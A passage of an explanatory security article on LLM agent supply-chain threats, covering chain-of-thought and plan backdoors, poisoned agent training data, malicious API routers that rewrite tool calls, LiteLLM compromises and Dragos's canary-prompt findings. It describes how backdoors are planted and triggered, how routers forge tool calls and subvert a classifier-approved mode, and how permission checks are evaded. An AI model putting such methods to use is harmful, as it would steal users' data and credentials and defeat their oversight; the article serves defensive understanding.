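The attack depends on the extra step. When the researchers added the trigger and changed the answers but left the reasoning alone, the success rate never exceeded 18.3%. With the extra step, it averaged 76.6% on Llama 2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5, 87.1% on PaLM 2 and 97.0% on GPT-4 across six sets of problems. These results suggested that models with stronger reasoning were easier to attack, though companies have long since replaced all four models.

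The rates mostly measure how often the model took the false step, which did not always lead to the answer the attacker wanted. On one set of maths problems, GPT-4 took the step 82.4% of the time with one type of trigger but reached the intended wrong answer only 47.1% of the time, because it often made other mistakes. The altered examples could also make a model less accurate when the trigger was absent. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same problems fell from 59.6% to 42.6%, which a careful customer might notice.

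In the paper's threat model, the attacker "has access to the user prompt and is able to manipulate it", but controls nothing else and cannot access the training data or the weights. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the attacker might be a company that sells prompt-writing services or someone who intercepts the prompt on its way to the model, but they don't list the API provider.

Both the examples and the user's question must contain the trigger, so the attacker has to control both parts of the prompt. The trigger's position in the question can also matter. On a set of school maths problems, the attack on GPT-4 worked 97% of the time with the trigger at the end and 10% with it at the beginning.

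The client could defend itself by shuffling the reasoning steps in each example. On the school maths problems, this lowered the attack's success rate against GPT-4 from 97.0% to 37.7%, but it also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling every word in the reasoning stopped nearly all the attacks but reduced accuracy to 53.5%. Users who write their own examples avoid the vendor's version of the attack without this loss of accuracy. Current models also reason step by step without examples, so fewer prompts need them.

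### BadChain on newer models

*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted BadChain to agents and tested it on newer models. This is not an exact replication, because the tasks and the attacker's goals differ. The attack might make a programming agent delete a database, a shopping agent buy the wrong item or a simulated car stop suddenly. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Programming | Answering questions | Driving | Using websites |
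|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 16.5% | 13.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.7% | 26.1% | 48.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 51.4% | 23.9% | 43.5% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.3% | 23.9% | 58.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.1% | 23.9% | 57.7% | 0% |

Outside the website tasks, attack success rates are well below those of 2024, and stronger models no longer seem easier to attack. Without an attack, GPT-4o mini completed the fewest driving tasks of the five models, yet the attack succeeded against it about as often as against Qwen3-Max and four times as often as against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

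The website results are hard to explain. The attack almost always worked on two models and never worked on GPT-4o mini or a Qwen model that can read images, although all four completed more than 96% of the tasks when nobody attacked them. The difference may come from how the test delivered the attack to each model. Three models also have the same rate for answering questions, to a tenth of a percentage point, so that test may reveal little about differences between models. The method did still work on some models from 2025, but a developer can't infer a rate for their successors from these numbers.

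### Example plans in the system prompt

Agent Security Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, applies a similar idea to the plans that many agents write before they act. In its "plan-of-thought" backdoor, the attacker adds example plans to the system prompt, *s*. Some of these contain the trigger and an extra step that serves the attacker. If the trigger later appears in the user's request, the agent tends to copy the extra step into its own plan. The attacker must be able to write *s*, which the developer can do without running the model.

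The benchmark covers ten kinds of work, including finance and online shopping, with more than 400 tools and 13 models. Its best-known result is an average success rate of 84.30%, the highest for any type of attack it tests. Those types include prompt injections and mixed attacks as well as the backdoor, so the figure shouldn't be read as the rate for the backdoor. The figure also comes from 2024 models. *RATION* (2026), which proposes an access control system for agents, used the benchmark with a newer model, GPT-4.1, but only for instructions hidden in tool results.

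In the workshop, a dishonest developer might include example plans in which the agent sends a copy of each invoice to an outside address whenever a certain phrase appears. The developer would then have to get that phrase into the bookkeeper's request. *DarkMind* (2025) instead hides the backdoor in the instructions of a customised model and uses a trigger that appears in the model's own reasoning, so the attacker doesn't have to alter what the user types.

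### Poisoned training data

A backdoor can also enter the model itself through fine-tuning, when a developer trains an existing model further on examples of a particular kind of work. For agents, these examples are usually records of tasks that list each thought, tool call and tool result in order. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who "creates the agent data" or trains the agent. This attacker could be a data supplier or a company that builds agents. The paper doesn't name the API provider as an attacker, and the attack doesn't require one, since anyone with the poisoned model can run it on their own machines.

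The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to shop online. In one version of the attack, the word "sneakers" in the user's request made the agent search only for Adidas shoes. With 40 poisoned records, about 2% of the training data, this worked in every test. In another version, the trigger was in a tool result. The agent searched normally, but if the results included Adidas shoes, it bought them even when others suited the user better. This worked in 78% of the tests, while a clean model chose Adidas in 9%. These results are also from 2024, on a model that was small even then.

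In another version of the attack, the final answer stays correct. The agent was trained to prefer one particular translation service whenever a user wanted something translated. The user gets a good translation, but whoever runs the service can read the text. If the workshop's agent sent every German invoice to such a service, the payments would all be right and *G* would have no reason to block them, but the service's operator would learn the workshop's prices.

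The researchers also tested a detector that flags unusual patterns in the model's internal state. It missed 83% to 100% of poisoned cases when set to raise false alarms on 5% of clean ones. They attribute this to the length of an agent's reasoning, in which the attacker's part may be only a short phrase.

### Three ways into the training supply chain

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared three attackers who want an agent to send a user's private details to an outside server. The comparison used a customer-service test, in which the agent calls tools, and a web-browsing test.

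| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Success in customer service | Success in web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Some of the training records | 97.1% with 100 poisoned records | 99.1% with 454 poisoned records |
| Publisher of a model | The weights that the developer starts from | Over 90% after clean fine-tuning | 100% after clean fine-tuning |
| Owner of a tool or website | What an agent reads while collecting training records | 100% | 91.7% |

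The data supplier needs to poison only a small share of the records, but the attack rarely works below a sharp threshold. In the customer-service test, 40 poisoned records had no effect and 80 produced a success rate of 1%, while 100 out of about 4,000 were almost always enough. The backdoor was easier to implant in larger models. With 5% of the records poisoned, the attack worked 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

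Publishers, the attackers whose name sounds most like an API provider, give their model away and don't run it. The paper says they "act as a model provider and release pretrained weights". An "unsuspecting developer" then downloads the weights, fine-tunes them on clean data and deploys the result. By then the attacker no longer controls anything and has to rely on the backdoor surviving the fine-tuning.

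The backdoor survived further training on thousands of clean examples. But a quarter to a half of the starting models' earlier training records contained the backdoor, so this test may overstate how well a backdoor trained on fewer poisoned records would last. A separate experiment started with only 5% poisoned records and continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for completing clean tasks. The agent's task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate stayed at 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in the clean tasks, so the backdoor didn't lower the reward and training didn't discourage it.

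The owner of a tool or website needs the least access. Developers often have a strong "teacher" agent browse or use tools, then train a cheaper model on records of what the teacher did. If the teacher reads a page with hidden instructions and follows them, its bad behaviour can end up in the training data. This attacker has no more access than the author of any web page, but can change the model for everyone who later uses it.

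The attack also requires the same hidden instructions to appear when the trained agent is in use, so part of its success is ordinary prompt injection. Boisvert and colleagues found that before the poisoned training, the instructions worked on the agent 17% of the time in customer service and 41% in web browsing. The training raised these rates to 100% and 91.7%.

The attack on the web data required poisoning 1,242 of about 54,000 records. A single page is unlikely to supply that many, so the attacker would need a popular site or many sites. The poisoned records also had to pass two filtering steps in the collection process.

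Screening the data could help more than the paper's conclusions suggest. One guard model caught 69.3% of the poisoned web records without flagging any clean ones, which would leave roughly 380. Boisvert and colleagues consider this enough for an attack because 225 records had some effect in their other web test. But if the threshold is as sharp as it was in customer service, 380 records might produce either a weak backdoor or a nearly perfect one. The other three guard models caught less than 7%. Another defence, which checks for unusual activity inside the model, detected every attack but also flagged 97% to 100% of harmless tasks.

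### Why a hostile provider needs no trigger

If the company running the workshop's model wanted the timber merchant's €1,840, it could write the payment call *y*₃ itself, with its own account number, and return it as the model's output. It wouldn't need worked examples, poisoned records or a trigger, and the attack wouldn't depend on how the model responded. *G* might still block the payment.

The provider can also choose when to attack without training a backdoor. The formula for *M*′ is an "if" statement, which ordinary code on the provider's server can implement by checking each request for a condition, returning a false output when the condition holds and otherwise returning the honest model's output. Such code costs less than a training run and is more dependable than a backdoor with a success rate of 78% or 97%. The condition can be a customer's name, a date or a payment above a certain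 amount. The provider can delete the code afterwards, whereas evidence of a backdoor stays in the model's weights, where anyone with a copy can study it.

This objection is correct for providers. A company that controls the outputs has little use for any of the four attacks because it could do better with less effort, so their success rates are not estimates of what a hostile API provider could achieve.

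The objection also applies to one of BadChain's own attackers. Someone who intercepts the prompt and can also alter the reply might as well do that instead of poisoning the prompt. BadChain is useful to an interceptor only if the replies travel by another path, as they might when the attacker has compromised a tool that formats the user's input. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a related attack, ICLAttack, whose attacker "can access the entire model deployment process". An attacker with that much access doesn't seem to need poisoned examples in the prompt.

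### Hiding from tests

One reply is that a trigger hides the attack from anyone who tests the agent. If a developer told the workshop's agent outright to pay the wrong account, the first trial payment would probably expose the instruction, but a backdoored agent would pass the same test. Chu notes that backdoors in models survive standard functional testing, and Boisvert and colleagues found that poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as clean ones.

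Attackers may improve a model to get people to use it. The attacker in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) checks that the backdoor works and that the model still does well on harmless tasks, so that others are likely to adopt it. In Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned agents were much better at their tasks than the same models before fine-tuning, so a developer comparing the two would have chosen the poisoned one.

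This reply explains why the attackers in all four studies would want a trigger. It doesn't give an API provider a reason to put one in the weights, because a condition in the server's code passes the same tests. One exception would be an employee of the provider who can slip records into the training data but has no access to the servers. Another would be a provider that has to prove to its customers which code it runs, since the model's weights could then be the only place left to hide an attack.

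Rarer triggers are harder to find by testing. No realistic number of tests will include a phrase of several rare words by chance, but the attacker then has to get that phrase to the agent. In the workshop, this would take one email. Customers will type a common word like "sneakers" themselves, but a tester who asks for sneakers a few times may notice that the agent always buys the same brand. *ConfGuard* (2025), which proposes a way to detect backdoors, similarly distinguishes triggers that the attacker sets off from triggers that users set off unknowingly. It describes the model's provider as the victim of the first kind and users as the victims of the second.

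The harmful action also has to fit the task. Boisvert and colleagues tried a backdoor that sent the agent to the attacker's website instead of leaking data. It worked 69% of the time, but the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks, which a user would soon notice.

### An honest company with a poisoned model

An honest provider may also serve a poisoned model without knowing it. Because such a provider would never falsify an output, an attacker who wants to reach its customers has to use the model. This justifies the threat models in *Watch Out for Your Agents!* and *Malice in Agentland*, where the attackers work upstream of the company that runs the agent. It doesn't justify those of BadChain or the plan-of-thought backdoor, because these attacks don't change the model.

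*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes a model on a third-party platform. A company adopts the model to save the cost of training its own. The backdoor is either in a small set of added weights or in a system prompt hidden from the company in the model's configuration. When the trigger appears, the model adds a link chosen by the attacker to its summaries and draft replies. Staff may then send the link to customers or save it in a template that others reuse.

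A digital signature doesn't help here, because the publisher who signs the model is the attacker. Truong-Le and colleagues note that signatures, hashes and records of a model's origin make a supply chain easier to inspect but don't establish that the model behaves safely.

An attacker could realistically be the provider of a model with downloadable weights, because almost anyone can publish one. Getting a company to adopt that model is harder, especially when well-known laboratories give away strong ones. To compromise a closed model, the attacker would have to get poisoned data into the provider's own training, and web pages seem the most plausible route. The evidence so far comes from simulations. Boisvert and colleagues used no live systems or real users' data, and their results don't show that anyone has attacked a deployed agent this way.

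### Vendors with less power than a provider

BadChain and the plan-of-thought backdoor make more sense for an attacker who writes part of the prompt and controls nothing else. A company that sells prompts, for example, can't simply replace the model's outputs. *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (2024), which proposes a defence against backdoors, assumes such an attacker. In its threat model, users hire outside companies to write prompts or help them connect to an API. These companies "could be malicious" but can't access the model's training data or parameters.

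Zhao Shuai, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University, points out in Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* that people often adopt publicly shared prompt templates. An attacker could put a backdoor in one of these, so users may be exposed without buying anything. Publishing a template takes about as little effort as sending an email, although the attacker then has to wait for someone to use it.

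The reply is a better defense of the plan-of-thought backdoor than of BadChain. A vendor who sells the workshop a system prompt with poisoned plans could later send the bookkeeper an invoice with an unusual reference number and hope that the bookkeeper copies it into a request. BadChain's trigger also has to be in the question, and for some problems it has to be in the right place, which is hard to arrange when someone else types the question. The attack is more practical if the vendor's software handles each request and can add the trigger itself.

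However, a vendor like that may have little need for a backdoor. If its software relays the workshop's requests and the model's replies, the vendor can change the account number in *y*₃ directly.

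## A router between the agent and the model

A vendor in that position runs a router, whatever it calls the product. Most people use routers for ordinary reasons. A router lets an agent reach several companies' models through one address with one key, and switch to another model when the first is unavailable. Some developers want lower prices. Crosley (2026) notes in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that routers are especially common where direct access to the providers is restricted or expensive.

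Some companies run a router on their own servers, often the open-source program LiteLLM. Others use a hosted service such as OpenRouter, which offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers. Resellers also sell cheap access through online marketplaces.

### Two encrypted connections

TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, keeps outsiders from reading or changing what passes between a client and a server. When a developer enters a router's address in the client's settings, the client's TLS connection ends at the router. The router decrypts the request, picks a provider and sends the request on over a second TLS connection. The reply comes back the same way. Each connection keeps outsiders out, but the router has the full text of every request and reply. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that this is how a router normally works, so a dishonest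 operator doesn't have to break any encryption.

In the notation of the loop, the model returns *y*, the router delivers *ỹ*, and the client acts on *ỹ*. If the router is honest, *ỹ* is the same as *y*. The client receives only *ỹ*, so it can't compare the two. The router can change one account number or web address in a tool call, leave the model's explanation untouched, and still deliver a valid tool call.

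Even a difference between *y* and *ỹ* wouldn't prove an attack. OpenRouter documents plugins that compress text, apply safety rules or repair faulty responses, and it can list the ones that changed a request or reply. But the router supplies that list, so a dishonest router could leave plugins out.

Routers can also sit behind other routers. A developer might buy access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao, who buys it from an aggregator. The aggregator might then go through OpenRouter to reach the company that hosts the model. The developer's client connects directly only to the reseller, but every intermediary can read and change the traffic.

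### 428 routers from the resale market

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers, bought through Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and shops hosted on Shopify, and 400 free ones collected from public communities. According to Crosley, the researchers opened an account on each router, connected a coding agent in a sandbox and gave it tasks that normally involve running commands, installing software packages and changing files. They ran every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it had rewritten a tool call to use an attacker-controlled command or package.

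They also sent canary credentials through the routers. These are fake keys whose use reveals that someone has read them. Most were for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The researchers also planted a real key to a small amount of the cryptocurrency ether.

| Observed behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the malicious code behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
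| Used an AWS canary credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took ether using the planted key | 0 | 1 |

One of the two routers with triggers did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests, so a developer who tested it with ten would have seen nothing wrong. The other altered tool calls only when the agent was running without human approval on a project written in Rust or Go. Other routers may have had triggers that the tests never set off, so the nine found to deliver malicious code are a minimum. The operators of those nine weren't necessarily dishonest, because the code could have come from a service further along the chain, and several of the free routers could have been passing traffic to the same one.

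Nine out of 428 is 2.1%, but this rate can't be generalized to all routers because the sample came from a low-cost resale market, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free routers ran on one of two open-source templates. Liu and colleagues did not test OpenRouter, LiteLLM or the routers that large companies offer under contract. The figure for paid routers is imprecise even for the resale market. If the 28 paid routers had been a random sample, finding one bad router would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. So the results don't show whether paid routers are safer or more dangerous than free ones.

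The researchers also tested how easily traffic reaches a router that its users never chose. They set up decoy relay services with weak security on 20 domains and 20 other internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and strangers began sending other people's requests through them. About 2 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, passed through the decoys. This traffic exposed 99 credentials and included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was carrying out tool calls without asking for approval, so a malicious operator could have taken control of those users' machines by altering one command.

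In a similar test, the researchers leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in chat groups and forums where router operators trade access. People who found the key used it to process 100 million tokens, including more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers often couldn't tell whether these people were router operators. Either way, an account's owner may be able to see the traffic of anyone secretly using it.

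### Checks on the client

Liu and colleagues also built a malicious router and connected it to four agent frameworks, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None checked whether the provider's reply had been changed. The altered tool calls arrived in a valid form at least 99.6% of the time, but the attack's success rate could be lower because a sandbox or a request for the user's approval could still have stopped the action.

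The researchers then tested three defences that a developer can add without the provider's help, using generated examples rather than traffic from the 428 routers. The most effective was a permission check that blocked any command that downloaded from an unlisted domain or installed an unlisted package. It stopped all 1,000 malicious calls and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless ones. But the check failed every time when the simulated attacker knew about it. The attacker could put the malicious code on a permitted domain, or plant a script earlier and run it later with a harmless-looking command.

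The second defence scored each tool call for unusual features. It flagged 89.0% of plain attacks but only 50.0% of attacks that swapped a package for one with a similar name. It flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, which would mean about 13 false alarms a day for an agent that makes 200 calls. With a stricter threshold that held false alarms to 1%, it caught 43.5% of the plain attacks and almost none of the package swaps.

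The third defence was a log of every request and reply. It can help a company work out afterwards which sessions and credentials a bad router handled, but it can't stop an attack.

The workshop's *G* should do better than the permission check in this test because it only has to compare an amount and an account number with fixed limits and records. A shell command can do almost anything the user can, so a list of permitted domains leaves an attacker many other options. None of these checks can confirm that *ỹ* is what the model wrote. That would require a signature from the provider or, as Xie and colleagues propose, a router that can prove which code it runs.

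### What coding agents carry out

An altered tool call does harm only if the client executes it. Fu, Li and colleagues measured how often Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode execute such calls in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026). They chose three real bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark, and recorded a model's replies while an agent worked on each. They then replayed the recordings with one malicious tool call inserted at a random point. Because the rest of each reply stayed the same, they could attribute changes in the agent's behaviour to the tampering.

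The researchers wrote 400 malicious calls by hand, 100 each to run hostile code, introduce bugs, steal private data and plant compromised packages. They inserted each call into each of the three tasks, which gave 1,200 runs for every combination of settings.

They also varied how well the router hid the call. In the crudest version, the router replaced the model's whole reply with the malicious call. In the next, it left the reply intact and added the call at the end. In a third, a language model also rewrote the explanation so that the extra action seemed to belong there. In the most elaborate version, the router generated a new reply one token at a time, using a mixture of two sets of probabilities:

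*p*(next token) = 0.75 *p*⁺(next token) + 0.25 *p*⁻(next token)

*p*⁻ is the model's prediction given only the task, and *p*⁺ is its prediction given the task, its original reply, the malicious call and instructions to work the call in. The new reply reads naturally, with no visible break where the call was added. But the router needs the model's full next-token probabilities, which it normally wouldn't have if it only relays a closed model.

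The agents didn't block a single malicious call in any version. This was expected in the main test, because the researchers had put all four agents in modes that approve every action, but stricter modes failed too. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to limit it to reading files. That limit is an instruction to the model, so it had no effect on a tool call that the model didn't write. Automatic review failed because the client sent its review requests through the same router, which could tamper with the answers.

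Fu and colleagues didn't test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so their study doesn't show how often a developer would notice a strange command. The developer probably wouldn't notice the tampering from the finished work. In tests with four models behind Claude Code, it lowered the share of tasks completed by 0.91 to 7.28 percentage points.

Adding outside checks helped somewhat. A list of permitted domains and packages blocked 31% to 44% of the malicious calls, depending on how the router had hidden them. A second model, which the client contacted directly instead of through the router, reviewed each call and blocked 39% to 64% of the malicious ones. About half of the calls that the worst reviewer blocked were harmless.

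Liu and colleagues' similar list had blocked 100% of the attacks it was tested on. The two teams' results differ mainly because they chose different attacks. Every attack in Liu and colleagues' test involved an unlisted domain or package, but a quarter of Fu and colleagues' attacks introduced bugs, which usually involve neither.

The study used only three tasks and ran each combination of task and malicious call once, so the exact percentages could differ elsewhere. It still shows fairly clearly that an agent that approves its own actions has little protection once its router becomes malicious.

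### LiteLLM in 2026

A company that runs its own router doesn't have to trust a reseller, but an attacker can still take over the router. This happened repeatedly to LiteLLM in 2026. The program is an attractive target because it is widely used and each installation holds a company's keys to several providers. Its packaged version had been downloaded more than 240 million times by mid-year.

On 24 March, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. LiteLLM's statement, *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), reported that the code appeared to search for passwords, login keys and cloud credentials and send them to a domain with a name like LiteLLM's. LiteLLM later said that PyPI quarantined the versions after about 40 minutes.

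Accounts differ on how the attacker got in. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the attack to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's public package instead of a private one with the same name. LiteLLM believes the attacker stole publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner in its build system. LiteLLM's explanation is more credible because the company could examine its own systems.

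Liu and colleagues treat the March incident as an example of large-scale router tampering. The malicious code was in the file that runs LiteLLM's server, so it could have read or changed everything passing through. But LiteLLM's statement describes only credential theft, not altered replies.

In June, Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* showed what an attacker could do with the replies. It described how anyone with an ordinary account on a company's LiteLLM server could combine several flaws to become an administrator and run code there. One flaw was that a setting meant to limit what a key could do also let users give a key powers they didn't have themselves.

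The researchers then attacked a developer who was using Claude Code through the compromised router. Claude Code was in a mode where a classifier, rather than the developer, approves each tool call. When the developer typed "hello", the router replaced the model's reply with a forged tool call and altered the safety check so that the call seemed acceptable. Claude Code ran it, which gave the researchers control of the developer's machine. The router then deleted the forged call from the next request, so the model had no record of it.

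This was a demonstration, and a complete fix was available before the details became public. Obsidian Security dates the fix to 25 April, while The Hacker News (2026) cites GitHub's date of 2 May. The attacker also needed an account, but in a large company the attacker could be any employee or anyone who had stolen an employee's key.

Microsoft (2026) reported in August that criminals had broken into LiteLLM servers, and described an attack on one that was exposed to the internet. The attackers probably got in by combining a flaw that let them run commands with another that weakened the login check. They copied the provider keys and the database of customers' keys, tried to set up cryptocurrency mining, and gave themselves a way to return. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* also reports that attackers searched the memory of running servers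 for LiteLLM's master key.

The attackers in Microsoft's case could run code as the router, so they could probably have altered replies as Obsidian Security did, but Microsoft doesn't report that they tried. Stolen keys and computing power are easy to turn into money, whereas a forged tool call is useful only if the agent that runs it can reach something valuable. Apart from demonstrations, the only altered tool calls reported in these cases came from the resale routers that Liu and colleagues tested.

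*Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker compromised LiteLLM's release system on 21 October and published version 1.107.0 with malware that steals credentials and loads tools for remote control. The bad release in March did not affect customers who used the official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, but this time the attacker published the malicious version there as well as on PyPI.

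### Compared with a hostile email

A hostile router can change the account number after the model has written a correct *y*₃, which the fraudster who emails the workshop can't do. Training the model to resist injections doesn't prevent this, and neither does filtering incoming emails, because the attack doesn't depend on anything the model reads. OpenAI's failure rate of 0.21% for injected instructions is therefore irrelevant to this attack.

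An attacker who controls the router also has far more information than the EchoLeak attacker did. They can read the bookkeeper's request, the invoices and the supplier's account number, and can wait for a large payment before acting. They can also change what the model receives. If the bookkeeper later asks whether the merchant was paid, the attacker can remove the evidence from the request before it reaches the model.

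*G* would still block the altered payment, but it checks only tool calls, and the router can also change the agent's messages to the bookkeeper. The router could add a line to the weekly report saying that the merchant has changed banks and that someone should update the records. The bookkeeper would be wary of a stranger's email saying this but might believe the workshop's own agent. If the bookkeeper changed the account details, *G* would allow the next payment to the new account. The workshop can prevent this by phoning the merchant before changing any bank details. This also protects against fraudulent emails.

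Gaining control of a router that carries other people's requests is harder than sending an email. An attacker has to attract customers, break into a router that already has some, or get another router to forward its traffic. Liu and colleagues' decoys suggest that, at least in the resale market, getting traffic forwarded can take little more than setting up a badly secured server and waiting. The attacker still reaches only people whose requests pass through that router. If the workshop's client connects directly to the provider, it avoids hostile routers.

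## Providers that were breached or broke their promises

A client that connects directly to the provider still sends it the system prompt, the bookkeeper's requests and every invoice. The safety of this data depends on the provider's honesty and security, and a customer can see little of either. In November 2026 the security company Dragos published an experiment that tested both. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, reported three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings (Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*).

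### Bait in every prompt

Between July and November, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained web links, passwords and canary credentials that appeared nowhere else. The canary credentials were keys to empty AWS accounts that logged every attempt to use them. As KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains, the team could match each attempt to a single prompt, and so to the model, router and privacy setting involved.

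An unused key doesn't show that nobody read it, because a reader may ignore it or recognise the bait, so the experiment can only give a minimum. An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, because software opens links automatically for many reasons, such as checking them for malware, while nobody has an innocent reason to log in to a stranger's AWS account.

Dragos used two methods to find out which companies had handled each request. It included the address of an image on its own server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its IP address. It also sent slightly faulty requests, and each router wrapped the next service's error message in its own, which exposed the chain of services. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

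### Intruders at three hosting companies

Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that attackers were stealing data from three companies that host models. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, and Dragos has not named them. The earliest breach dates from mid-July. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. The companies were also processing real customers' requests, which Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied too.

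In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention (ZDR) flag, which means the provider isn't supposed to store prompts and responses after processing them. ZDR reduces what an intruder can find in storage, but it can't stop an intruder from copying requests as they arrive. That seems to have happened in the October breach, because some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. This is Dragos's inference, and nobody has confirmed it.

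The attackers tested some keys within hours. They looked for stored files and more passwords, tried to switch on AI models at the account owner's expense, and tried to create new users so they could return. Keys sent to two of the providers turned up together on one rented server, which suggests that the same attacker had broken into both.

The workshop's invoices contain no AWS keys, but a fraudster who had read them could write a much more convincing fake.

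### Resellers who kept the prompts

Attackers can also read requests by selling model access themselves, without breaking into a provider. On an open marketplace for model access, the seller with the lowest price gets the request. Dragos found sellers who offered models cheaply, switched on the built-in request logging and read the requests. To the buyer, such a seller is the API provider, though it may only be passing requests on. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, adds that some of the cheap capacity runs on stolen keys.

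The sellers that Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. One, on a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into a login for one of the researchers' servers, which takes little skill. A customer can also reach such a seller without choosing to. Dragos found a router that was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. The router's operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

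China's Ministry of State Security warned developers in June about grey-market relay services for foreign models, citing privacy breaches and illicit trade in data (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

### Links opened by a Chinese laboratory

Between July and October, the systems of a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, and in about two thirds of those marked "no data collection" or ZDR (zero data retention). Dragos had sent some of these prompts to US companies that resell the laboratory's models. Moore's post didn't name the laboratory, but Reuters reported on 26 November that it was MiniMax, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026).

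MiniMax had published an explanation two days earlier, which *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises. A security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had disabled the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the links from those logs. In the requests it checked, it had found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties, apart from the opened links.

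A security scanner could plausibly explain why links were opened on this scale. But a secret link is part of the prompt, so by MiniMax's own explanation, the company stored part of some requests that customers had marked as not to be stored.

The explanation may not cover everything Dragos saw. Twenty-four days after the team sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full link. KBY Technologies infers that the full prompt was stored, but a log of links would also explain the post. An employee looking into Dragos's complaint might have found the link there and shown it to colleagues.

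After the link-opening stopped on 22 October, Dragos saw attempts to download private code mentioned in the MiniMax prompts. A scanner explains these attempts less well than it explains the link-opening. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) reports that MiniMax didn't comment on the attempts or on the Feishu chat. Nobody has publicly established who made the download attempts, so they don't prove that MiniMax was stealing code.

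Dragos recorded large US providers opening customers' links, as MiniMax did. One of the US providers opened a link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

### What OpenRouter did

The hosted router OpenRouter responded on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), announcing that it had removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (each endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). Dragos had flagged some of those providers, but OpenRouter withdrew the status from other endpoints as a precaution, so 125 isn't a count of broken promises. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

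By 1 December OpenRouter still hadn't named the three providers it removed. They may or may not be the three that Dragos found breached. To find out whether a particular company leaked, a customer therefore has to rely on OpenRouter's notifications or on what the company itself says.

OpenRouter's emails were more specific than its public statement. In one, OpenRouter warned that third parties might have read both the prompts sent to MiniMax models and the replies (송, 2026, *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*). Atlas Cloud, a US company that resells MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

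OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously. It is also checking whether providers forward requests to other companies, and it wants validation before restoring ZDR status to any endpoint. These checks should help because a ZDR flag binds only the company that receives the request, which may pass it on.

### Which model is answering

Dragos's bait could show only that someone had read a prompt. A provider could have returned a false payment call without triggering a canary, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether anyone altered a response.

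Researchers have looked for one kind of alteration, in which a provider advertises one model and runs another. Providers usually do this to save money, since it is cheaper to run a smaller model or a quantised one, whose numbers are stored less precisely. In the loop's notation, the provider replaces *M* with a cheaper model, which changes *y*, though the provider has no plan to rob the customer.

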